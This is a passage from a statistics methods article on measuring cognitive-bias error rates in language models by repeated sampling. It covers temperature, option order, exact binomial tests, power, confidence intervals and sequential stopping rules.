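To limit this problem, researchers should specify an exact model version, collect the responses within a short period, and record the date, provider and settings. When comparing two prompts, they should also alternate between them. Imperatrice and colleagues collected responses to the original and edited versions of their tasks in separate runs, and acknowledge that they can't rule out a change in the service between runs. But in their anchoring experiment, they randomized the irrelevant number from call to call, which spreads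 any such change across all conditions.

### What temperature does to the error rate

The error rate belongs to a prompt *under particular settings*, and on models that allow it to vary, temperature is usually the most important one. The probabilities of the possible next words come from scores that the model gives them. The software divides these scores by the temperature T and then converts them:

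p_i = e^(y_i / T) / Σ_j e^(y_j / T)

Here y_i is the score of word i, and the sum runs over all the words.

Suppose a model must answer with a single letter, A for the conjunction (the wrong answer) or B for the correct answer, and gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, so the probability of the wrong answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 4 and 2, whose exponentials are 54.60 and 7.39. The probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.88, even though the model and its original scores are the same.

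As the temperature falls further, the answer with the larger score gets almost all the probability. At 0.1, the model in the example would answer correctly about once in 22,000 tries. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the word with the highest score instead. The error rate is then 1 if the wrong answer has any lead, and 0 otherwise.

A perfect run at temperature zero is much weaker evidence of a reliable bias than it looks. Twenty wrong answers out of 20 give a two-sided p-value of 0.000002 against a baseline of one half. But a model that scores the wrong answer 1.01 and the right answer 1.00 would also produce that run, and at a temperature of 1 it would err only 50.25 percent of the time. The first response already showed which answer was most likely, and the other 19 added nothing. The 100 percent error rate applies to a product that runs at temperature zero,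 but it doesn't carry over to other temperatures.

When the model writes out its reasoning first, sampling at temperature zero may not even produce its most likely answer. Suppose a response can open with one of three words. The most likely word, with probability 0.4, always leads to the wrong answer, and the other two, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, always lead to the right one. The model would always be wrong at temperature zero but right 60 percent of the time at temperature 1.

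Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, chose temperature zero to make their results reproducible. They gave three models each item with and without a feature meant to trigger a bias, and measured bias as the difference. They used thousands of different items, which partly makes up for the lack of repetition. But each comparison is crude, because on a two-option item, a trigger that moves the probability of the biased answer from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the response, while one that moves it from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the response unchanged.

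The Jev study shows both distortions, with a large shift in probability barely changing the choices in one task and a smaller shift changing them a lot in another. Jev always chooses the option with the highest probability, so its choices behave like responses at temperature zero. In the original framing task, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, but the certain option's share of responses fell only from 100 to 97 percent. In a task about eliminating risks, reversing the options lowered the probability of the better program from 66.8 to 53.0 percent and its share of responses from 99.6 to 65.6 percent.

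### How much "deterministic" settings still vary

Google's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, all now old, on eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

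With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 percent of questions about logical ordering, but on only 50 of 100 college mathematics questions. It was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 44 of the mathematics questions. Mixtral, a smaller open model, was consistent on only 7 of them. The models were generally less consistent when their responses were longer, which makes sense because each additional word is another chance for two runs to diverge.

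The cause is probably how providers run the models. To save time, they process requests from many users together, and the grouping can slightly change how numbers are rounded. If two words have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response depends on that choice. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the commercial systems, but when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without such optimizations, its results were fully repeatable.

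The variation that remains at temperature zero is not a good substitute for sampling. It comes from the provider's workload, not the model's probabilities, so getting eight wrong answers out of ten this way does not estimate the error rate at any normal temperature. Requests sent together may also share the same conditions, in which case their responses aren't independent.

### What current models let the researcher set

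Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for many current reasoning models, which work through a problem in text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperatures or let the user turn reasoning off. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. On Amazon's cloud service, requests must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

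Google's approach is more likely to mislead experimenters. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores custom temperatures and doesn't mention an error message. A researcher could set the temperature to zero, receive normal-looking responses, and report a temperature that the model never used. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which covers a later model, tells developers to remove the parameter.

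Researchers can still adjust the amount of reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three thinking levels, with medium as the default. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, with high as the default, and users can switch thinking off only at high effort or below. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that thinking is always on for that model and that effort controls its depth. Researchers should therefore fix and report the effort level as carefully as they used to report temperature. They should also report the model version, because the same label may not mean the same thing across versions. Anthropic changed how many words of thinking each level allows between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

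Being unable to set a model's temperature has some advantages for this method. Researchers can't accidentally test the model at temperature zero, and most users get the provider's default anyway. But researchers also can't measure how the error rate depends on temperature or reproduce older studies at their original settings.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Repeated sampling is unnecessary for some models because their software reports the probability of each answer, usually as a logarithm called a logprob. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, a single request at a temperature of 1 would return −0.313 for A and −1.313 for B. The error rate is therefore e^(−0.313), or 0.73. Estimating it to within three percentage points by counting would take about 840 responses.

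This works only if the first word of the response shows which option the model chose, so the prompt should ask for a single letter. The model may still give some probability to other first words, such as "(A" or "Answer". The researcher therefore has to add up the probabilities of the variants that clearly belong to each option and check that little probability is left over.

Jev gives probabilities directly with each answer, and they help to interpret its worst result. When it chose the conjunction in all 500 responses to the edited problem, it gave the correct option an average probability of under 3 percent in both orders, so the choice rule wasn't exaggerating a near tie. Jev's developer trained the probabilities to match how often an answer is correct, but they aren't error rates, because Jev doesn't pick options at random in those proportions. For example, it always picks an option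 with a probability of 94 percent.

Direct reading fails once a model reasons before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning that came before it, and by that point the model has usually made up its mind. The error rate is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(wrong) = Σ_r P(r) × P(wrong | r)

where r stands for one possible stretch of reasoning. Suppose that 70 percent of these stretches lead to the wrong answer with probability 0.99, and the rest lead to it with probability 0.01. The error rate is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. But a researcher who reads the probability at the end of one response will see either 0.99 or 0.01. Nobody can list every possible stretch of reasoning, so the only way to estimate the average is to sample many responses, which is what repetition does.

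In any case, providers often withhold logprobs. GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer them. According to an error message that a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they aren't available for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Where a model allows it, turning reasoning off to get logprobs would give the error rate of a model that answers without reasoning, which could be quite different from its error rate with reasoning on.

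### The order of the options

A model can answer the Linda problem correctly just because the correct option comes first. In an early informal experiment, five small language models, the largest with about 1.6 billion parameters, were given a version of the problem with the correct option first, and they strongly preferred it. When the experimenter reversed the options, the models still preferred the first one, regardless of its content. If the experimenter had tested only the original order, the models would have appeared to respect the conjunction rule.

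The order of options affects larger models too. On opinion questions, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent expected by chance. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30, 56 and 66 percent of cases respectively. Some of those reversals may be noise, because near ties can flip between runs even at temperature zero, the setting used here. But noise could hardly explain the preference for the first option.

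After Jev gave contradictory results on the original and edited conjunction problems, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios to test the effect of option order more thoroughly. The scenarios varied in subject, wording, plausibility and language. They collected 250 responses to each scenario in each order, 15,000 in total. Jev wrongly chose the conjunction in 54 percent of them. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, in both orders. Across all scenarios, accuracy averaged 52.3 percent when the correct option came first and 39.8 percent when it came second.

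In two of the scenarios, accuracy was 0 percent in one order and 100 percent in the other. Pooling the 500 responses for either scenario gives exactly 250 correct answers and a two-sided p-value of 1, which is consistent with random guessing even though the order determined every one of Jev's answers.

To correct for option order, a researcher has to measure its effect on each problem, because models do not always favor the first option. In the task about eliminating risks, Jev chose the better program less often when it came first.

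The simplest way to do this is to collect half of the responses in each order and count the errors separately. The table shows three invented results with the same total. The last column gives the result of Fisher's exact test comparing the two orders.

| Wrong, conjunction first | Wrong, conjunction second | Wrong in total | p-value for a difference between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 1 |
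| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.023 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.00001 |

The pooled test classes all three rows as inconclusive. In the last row, separate tests of the two orders class one as wrong and the other as right, each with a p-value of 0.002. In the middle row, neither order differs significantly from chance by itself, and the effect appears only when the two orders are compared.

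Since a prompt includes the order of its options, each order needs its own test. If a model is significantly wrong in both orders, its preference for the conjunction can't come from position alone. If it is significantly wrong in only one, the error should be reported as dependent on order. Choosing the order at random for each response makes the pooled count a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it can hide this dependence, because an average of 0.5 can come from a rate of 0 in one order and 1 in the other.

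### When nearly all the answers are the same

Even at ordinary settings, a model may give the same answer almost every time. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) calls this the "correct answer" effect. The paper describes an attempt to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of human participants. Six of the studies could not be analyzed because the responses barely varied. Despite the effect's name, some of the questions concerned political orientation or moral philosophy, where no answer is correct. Most of the uniform answers, but not all, stayed the same when the options were reordered.

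The exact binomial test works even when every answer is the same, because 20 out of 20 is just an extreme count. Comparisons between conditions can be harder to interpret when answers barely vary. Many psychology studies report an effect size, which is the difference between two average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses in one condition are 4 on a seven-point scale and ten are 5, and the numbers are reversed in the other condition. The averages differ by 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the effect size is 9.8. People with the same averages and a more typical standard deviation of 1.5 would give an effect size of 0.65. If every response within each condition is the same, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

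Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found this inflation when they ran 14 studies on four models, with 1,000 responses for each setup and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes were above 4 and the largest was 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and significant in the opposite direction at another. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but also produced nonsense. At 1.5, two of the models gave usable results for only five of the 14 studies.

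Uniform answers can also hide an influence completely. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether to invest in a poor project, with and without money already spent on it. All 2,000 responses rejected the investment, so Fisher's test on the counts would give a p-value of 1. Yet in the original version, the money already spent raised the probability of investing from about 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. Researchers who see only the answers can't detect a shift like that, however many responses they collect.

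Identical answers can come from a strong tendency in the model as well as from a sampling fault. If the error rate is 0.99, ten responses will all be wrong about 90 percent of the time. The explanations given with the answers can help distinguish the two cases. Separate responses at a normal temperature usually differ in wording even when they agree on the answer, so ten explanations that match word for word suggest a cache or a fixed seed.

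## Computing the p-value and choosing how many responses to collect

The binomial test uses only the number of wrong responses and the total number of responses, whether the model repeats itself word for word or gives different reasoning each time. The p-value takes one line of code to compute. Choosing the total takes more thought because it determines which error rates the test can detect.

### The exact test, one-sided and two-sided

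Suppose k of n responses are wrong and the baseline is b. The one-sided p-value is the probability of getting k or more wrong responses if the error rate equals the baseline:

P(k or more wrong) = Σ C(n, i) × b^i × (1 − b)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

Suppose a model gives eight wrong responses out of ten, and the baseline is one half. Under that baseline, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong responses is equally likely. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to place the two right responses, so 45 sequences have exactly eight wrong ones. Another 11 sequences have nine or ten wrong responses, which makes 56 in total and gives a one-sided p-value of 56/1,024 = 0.055. The two-sided test also counts the 56 sequences with eight or more right responses, so its p-value is 112/1,024 = 0.109.

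A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would draw no conclusion from a surprising result in the opposite direction. The three-way rule doesn't meet this condition, because researchers use it to draw conclusions from departures in both directions. Testing in whichever direction the count leans doubles the rate of false alarms.

### When the baseline is not one half

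When the baseline is one half, the binomial distribution is symmetric, so doubling the probability in one tail gives the same result as adding the two tails. The distribution is asymmetric for any other baseline, and statisticians disagree about which counts in the opposite tail are as extreme as the observed one.

Suppose a question has five options, so random picking gives the biased answer with probability 0.2, and a model gives that answer in five of ten responses. Random picking produces five or more biased answers with probability 0.033. One definition of the two-sided p-value doubles this to 0.066. Another sums the probabilities of all counts that are no more likely than the observed one. Getting no biased answers has probability 0.8^10 = 0.107, well above the 0.026 for exactly five, so this definition adds no low counts and the p-value stays at 0.033.

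The result is significant under only one of the two definitions. Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, uses this case as an example and notes that the statistical language R follows the second definition and the package StatXact the first. The definitions can also differ in larger samples. For a count of 17 out of 101 and a baseline of 0.1, the p-values are 0.045 and 0.030, both significant. Kulinskaya recommends a third definition, which divides the probability of the observed tail by the probability of landing on that side. For the five-option question, it gives 0.052, just above the threshold.

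Doubling seems the best fit for the three-way rule. It is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at 0.025, one for each direction, so each label has its own limit on false alarms. The comparison of the seven models on the Wason card task followed this rule. A drawback of doubling is that one of the two tests may be unable to reach significance. For example, with ten responses and a baseline of 0.2, even a model that never gives the biased answer doesn't differ significantly from random picking.

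### How many wrong answers it takes

The table shows the smallest count that is significant against a baseline of one half, at the two-sided 0.05 level.

| Responses | Smallest significant count | Share of responses | p-value at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.043 |
| 50 | 33 | 66% | 0.033 |
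| 100 | 61 | 61% | 0.035 |

Five responses are too few for a significant result, because even if all five are wrong, the p-value is 2/32 = 0.063. The same thresholds apply to correct answers, so a model that answers 15 of 20 correctly does significantly better than chance.

Because counts are whole numbers, the p-value can take only certain values. With ten responses, counts of five to ten wrong give p-values of 1, 0.754, 0.344, 0.109, 0.021 and 0.002. A researcher who sets the significance level at 0.05 therefore has a real false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent, the probability that random picking produces nine or more answers of one kind. With 20 responses the rate is 4.1 percent, and the last column of the table gives it for the other sample sizes. The rate never exceeds 5 percent, so the exact test is somewhat conservative. It raises fewer false alarms than the significance level allows, but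 it also misses more real departures from random picking.

Researchers don't always base their cutoffs on such a table. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and sampled 30 responses to each question. They called a model biased on a question if at least 20 of the 30 responses agreed. On a two-option prompt, 20 is one response short of significance. The p-value is 0.099, so a model that picked at random would be called biased about one time in ten. This hardly matters for their questions, which are open-ended and have so many possible answers that 20 responses would almost never match by chance. But anyone who uses the cutoff for the Linda problem would need to raise it to 21.

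### What the test can miss

If a count is not significant, the model may be picking at random, or the researcher may have collected too few responses to detect a real tendency. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true error rate has some particular value. For ten responses and an error rate of 0.7, it is the probability of nine or ten wrong responses:

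10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 + 0.7^10 = 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.149

The next table gives the power for other numbers of responses and other error rates, again with a baseline of one half.

| Responses | Error rate 0.6 | Error rate 0.7 | Error rate 0.8 | Error rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 13% | 42% | 80% | 99% |
| 30 | 18% | 59% | 94% | over 99% |
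| 50 | 24% | 78% | 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 46% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

With ten responses, the test fails to detect a 70 percent error rate in 85 out of 100 experiments. Several studies from 2024 used ten responses. That is enough to detect a model that nearly always gives the biased answer, but a nonsignificant result with so few responses is very weak evidence against a moderate bias.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Ten responses give a significant surplus of errors only if at least 90 percent are wrong. If the true error rate is 70 percent, every experiment that detects the surplus will overstate that rate by at least 20 percentage points.

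Because the p-value changes in jumps, collecting one more response can reduce the power. Eight wrong out of nine is significant, with a p-value of 0.039, but eight out of ten isn't. At an error rate of 0.7, the test therefore has a power of 20 percent with nine responses and only 15 percent with ten, which is a popular choice.

### Choosing the number in advance

To choose the number of responses, the researcher first decides on the smallest departure from the baseline that would matter. Statistics can't settle this. A researcher might decide, for example, that an error rate below 0.7 on a two-option prompt isn't worth calling a reliable bias. The next choice is the power, for which 80 percent is a common target. An approximate formula then gives the number of responses:

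n ≈ [ (1.96 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − b) ]²

Here b is the baseline and q is the smallest error rate worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 0.05 level and the 0.84 from the target of 80 percent power. For b = 0.5 and q = 0.7, the expression in brackets is (0.98 + 0.385) / 0.2 = 6.82, and its square is about 47.

The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve, so the researcher should check its result against exact binomial probabilities. In this case, the smallest number of responses that reaches 80 percent power is 49, where the threshold is 32 wrong responses and the power is 81 percent. With 50 responses, the threshold rises to 33 and the power falls to 78 percent.

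Smaller departures from one half take many more responses to detect. Detecting an error rate of 0.8 takes 20 responses, but 0.6 takes about 194 and 0.55 about 780. Halving the departure roughly quadruples the number of responses needed. If the prompts are short, collecting hundreds of responses may still cost very little, and the researcher then has no good reason to collect only ten. The number of responses is a bigger constraint when a reasoning model writes thousands of words before each answer, or when there are several hundred prompts to test.

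These figures are for a single prompt. Testing many prompts at once calls for stricter thresholds, and therefore more responses for each.

### Confidence intervals

For eight wrong responses out of ten, the p-value is 0.109, and a confidence interval adds the range of error rates compatible with the data. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval contains every error rate that the exact test, with doubled tails, would not reject as a baseline at the 0.05 level. Its lower limit is the error rate at which eight or more wrong responses would have a probability of 0.025, and its upper limit is the rate at which eight or fewer would have that probability. The interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. It includes one half, as it must when the p-value is above 0.05, but also 0.95, so the model could be picking at random or could be wrong almost every time.

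The p-value and the confidence interval should use the same definition of a two-sided test. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, points out that R's standard function for the binomial test uses different ones. It computes the p-value by adding the probabilities of all counts no more likely than the observed one, but reports the Clopper-Pearson interval, which matches a p-value computed by doubling the smaller tail probability. For five biased answers out of ten and a baseline of 0.2, the p-value is 0.033, which rejects the baseline at the 5% level, but the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which includes it. With a baseline of 0.5, the two definitions agree, so this contradiction can't arise.

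Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. To guarantee this, they are usually wider than they need to be. The Wilson interval is an approximation that gives up the guarantee and is usually narrower:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of wrong responses and z is 1.96. The center of the interval is about what p would be if the researcher added two wrong and two right responses to the data. The center is therefore closer to one half than p is, and the limits stay between 0 and 1.

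The textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), has no such protection. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers should stop using this interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely both performed well, and the researchers recommend them.

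The table compares the four methods on three invented results.

| Method | 8 of 10 wrong | 10 of 10 wrong | 80 of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Bayesian | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

For eight errors in ten responses, the textbook interval extends to an impossible error rate of 105 percent. The lower limit is a more serious problem because it is above one half, which makes a nonsignificant result look significant. For ten errors in ten, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model always errs. A language model that strongly prefers one answer will often produce such unanimous counts.

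Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They still argue against it because it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample is large enough, and the better intervals are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples. The simulation behind the 92.5 percent figure assumed independent trials with one common success rate. That assumption fits repeated responses to one prompt better than it fits a benchmark of easy and hard questions, so the argument applies fully to the binomial method.

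The Wilson interval can still disagree with the exact test near the threshold. For 60 wrong responses out of 100, the interval runs from 0.502 to 0.691 and just excludes one half, but the exact p-value is 0.057. It is sensible to use the exact test to classify the prompt and a Wilson interval to estimate the error rate. If readers are likely to use the interval as a test, a Clopper-Pearson interval is safer.

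### Sampling until the result is significant

Suppose that eight of the first ten responses are wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.109. Another ten responses would cost a few cents, so the researcher may want to collect them and test again. Because they would have stopped if the first test had been significant, this gives random picking two chances to produce a significant result. A single test after 20 responses has a false-alarm rate of 4.1 percent. Testing after ten, and again after 20 if the first test isn't significant, raises it to 5.4 percent.

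That increase is modest, but it grows as the researcher tests more often. A researcher who tests after each response can first stop after six identical answers, which random picking produces with probability 2/64, or 3.1 percent. If the first six answers are not identical, the researcher can still stop after nine responses if eight agree, which adds 2.3 percentage points. By the tenth response, the false-alarm rate is 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for a single test after ten responses.

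In 1969, the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the false-alarm rate grows with repeated testing of yes-or-no data with a baseline of one half. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their table by simulation. When the test ran after every observation at the 5 percent level, about 10 percent of the simulated experiments had produced a false alarm by the 20th observation, 17 percent by the 50th and 23 percent by the 100th. A researcher who kept adding observations and retesting could eventually get a significant result from a fair coin.

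In a survey cited in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), about 70 percent of behavioral scientists admitted to having looked at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments that compared two groups with no real difference between them. If the researcher tested after 20 observations per group and added ten more per group when the result wasn't significant, the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 7.7 percent. If the researcher started with ten per group and tested again each time one was added to each group, up to 50 per group, it reached 22.1 percent. *False-Positive Psychology* recommends choosing a stopping rule before collecting data, even an arbitrary one, and reporting it. This is easy with language models because a script can request all 50 responses before anyone sees the first.

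Researchers who want to check their results early can instead use a stricter threshold at each check. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an example where ten unadjusted tests raise the false-alarm rate from 5 to nearly 20 percent. Requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each of the ten checks brings the rate back to 5 percent. McPherson insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the checks in advance.

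Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply the same idea to AI benchmarks. They collect data in batches and use a threshold that accounts for checking the results repeatedly. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the confidence interval narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80 percent. Their method assumes that the test statistic approximately follows a bell curve, and they used batches of 100, so it suits benchmarks better than a prompt with 10 or 20 responses.

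Some newer methods don't require a schedule of looks at the data. *CELEUS* (2026) builds on confidence intervals that stay valid whenever the analyst stops, but these are wider than the interval from a fixed sample of the same size. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. This is coherent, but it doesn't limit false alarms to 5 percent, because someone who keeps sampling a fair coin until the Bayesian interval excludes one half will eventually succeed.

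### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test designed for checking the results after every response. At each check, it measures how much better one specific error rate fits the data than another.

Take error rates of 0.3 and 0.7. A wrong response is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable under the higher rate, and a right response is 3/7 times as probable. Each right response therefore cancels one wrong response, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the difference between the two counts:

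likelihood ratio = (7/3)^(wrong − right)

Wald's thresholds depend on the error risks that the researcher will accept. If both are 5 percent, sampling stops in favor of 0.7 once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and in favor of 0.3 once it falls to 1/19. A lead of three gives a ratio of 12.7, which is too small, and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the researcher stops when one answer leads by four. If a model answers wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, the researcher stops after the sixth response, with five wrong and one right, and decides in favor of 0.7.

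Because the lead jumps past the threshold, the actual risks are below 5 percent. If the true error rate is 0.7, the test decides for 0.3 with probability 1/(1 + 29.6), or 3.3 percent. On average it needs 9.3 responses, about half the 19 that a researcher would need to bring the risk that low by collecting a fixed number and going with the majority. However, the number of responses the sequential test needs varies from prompt to prompt and has no upper limit unless the researcher sets one.

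Checking after each response is also awkward when a script sends many requests in parallel. Clinical trials have a similar problem, and lecture notes from the LTCC recommend analyzing their observations in groups, which often keeps most of the reduction in sample size.

The test can distinguish a mostly wrong model from a mostly right one, but it has no inconclusive result for a model that is neither, which is a serious limitation for the three-way rule. If a model picks at random, one answer will still eventually lead by four, after 16 responses on average, and the test will accept 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability.

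To separate a bias from random picking, the researcher can compare 0.7 with 0.5 instead. Each wrong response then multiplies the ratio by 1.4 and each right one by 0.6, and the thresholds stay at 19 and 1/19. Because the rates are closer together, the test needs more responses, a little over 30 on average if either rate is true. A fixed sample with the same risks would need about 62. A second test of the same kind, comparing 0.5 with 0.3, can check whether the model answers wrongly less often than random picking would.

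After any of these tests, the observed share of wrong responses is a poor estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 0.7, the first four responses are all wrong 24 percent of the time, and the lead-by-four rule then stops with an observed share of 100 percent. A researcher who needs to estimate the error rate should collect a fixed number of responses. About 100 will estimate it to within ten percentage points.

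## Sorting prompts into right, wrong and inconclusive

Once each prompt has a count, the researcher can apply the three-way rule. A prompt with k wrong responses out of n, tested against a baseline b, is

- *wrong* if an error rate of b would produce k or more wrong responses with a probability of at most 0.025,
- *right* if an error rate of b would produce k or fewer wrong responses with a probability of at most 0.025,
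- *inconclusive* in all other cases.

With ten responses and a baseline of one half, a prompt is wrong if it has nine or ten errors, right if it has none or one, and inconclusive if it has two to eight. With 100 responses, the inconclusive range is 40 to 60 errors.

### What each label supports

"Wrong" supports the claim that the error rate is above the baseline, and "right" supports the claim that it is below. Neither label shows how far the rate is from the baseline. "Inconclusive" supports no claim about the error rate, and it doesn't mean the model picks at random.

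Strictly, the textbook two-sided test can reject the hypothesis that the rate *equals* the baseline, but it doesn't show whether the rate is higher or lower. *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (2017) points out that most practitioners run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, though sometimes only implicitly. The three-way rule makes both tests explicit.

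*Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2022) reviews a long line of work that treats tests as a choice between "above", "below" and "no decision", and shows the trade-off this involves. Suppose naming the wrong direction has a loss of 1 and making no decision has a loss of 0.025. A researcher minimizing expected loss should then name a direction only if it has less than a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. So using the usual 0.05 level roughly means treating one label in the wrong direction as being as bad as 40 inconclusive ones. That may be too strict for someone only screening prompts for further study.

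With these losses, some tests aren't worth running. If the true error rate is 0.6, labeling a prompt from ten responses has an expected loss of 0.0255, slightly more than the 0.025 for skipping the test and calling the prompt inconclusive.

The statisticians Jones and Tukey proposed a more lenient version in which each one-sided test uses the full 0.05, because they argued that a rate is never exactly equal to the baseline. With 30 responses, 20 errors would then be enough instead of 21. Their assumption is doubtful for language models, because a model that always picks the first option has an error rate of exactly one half when the researcher randomizes the order.

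In *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, Gelman (2023) thinks it is a mistake to treat a direction as settled just because p is below 0.05, having seen this go wrong too many times. The risk of getting the direction wrong is greatest when the true rate is close to the baseline. With an error rate of 0.52 and ten responses, the test classifies the prompt as wrong 1.5 percent of the time and right 0.8 percent of the time, so about a third of the significant results point in the wrong direction. At an error rate of 0.7, the problem practically disappears, because the test classifies the prompt as right only about once in 7,000 experiments.

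### Two reasons for an inconclusive result

Five errors in ten responses and 500 errors in 1,000 are both inconclusive, but for different reasons. Ten responses are too few to show much, while a thousand show that the error rate is close to one half. A significance test can't distinguish these cases. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its answers, makes the same point by distinguishing detection from certification.

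Equivalence testing is the standard solution. Lakens (2017) introduced many psychologists to the most common version, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher first chooses a band of error rates that are too close to the baseline to matter, say 0.4 to 0.6. The researcher then runs one test of the hypothesis that the rate is 0.6 or more, and another of the hypothesis that it is 0.4 or less. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that the rate lies inside the band. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the band.

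The table applies this check to five invented results, using exact intervals.

| Wrong responses | Three-way rule | 90% interval | Compared with the band 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | inconclusive | 0.22 to 0.78 | unresolved |
| 8 of 10 | inconclusive | 0.49 to 0.96 | unresolved |
| 500 of 1,000 | inconclusive | 0.47 to 0.53 | inside |
| 532 of 1,000 | wrong | 0.51 to 0.56 | inside |
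| 70 of 100 | wrong | 0.62 to 0.78 | above |

The result in the fourth row is both significantly worse than chance and practically equivalent to it. Both can be true because a large sample can detect a departure from chance that is too small to matter. A researcher who looks only at the three-way label would put this prompt in the same class as the one in the last row.

*REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) bases a decision rule on this comparison. If the interval lies inside the band, the researcher accepts that the rate is practically equal to the baseline. If the interval lies entirely outside the band, the researcher rejects that claim, and if it crosses an edge, the researcher remains agnostic. Small samples almost always, and appropriately, leave the researcher agnostic.

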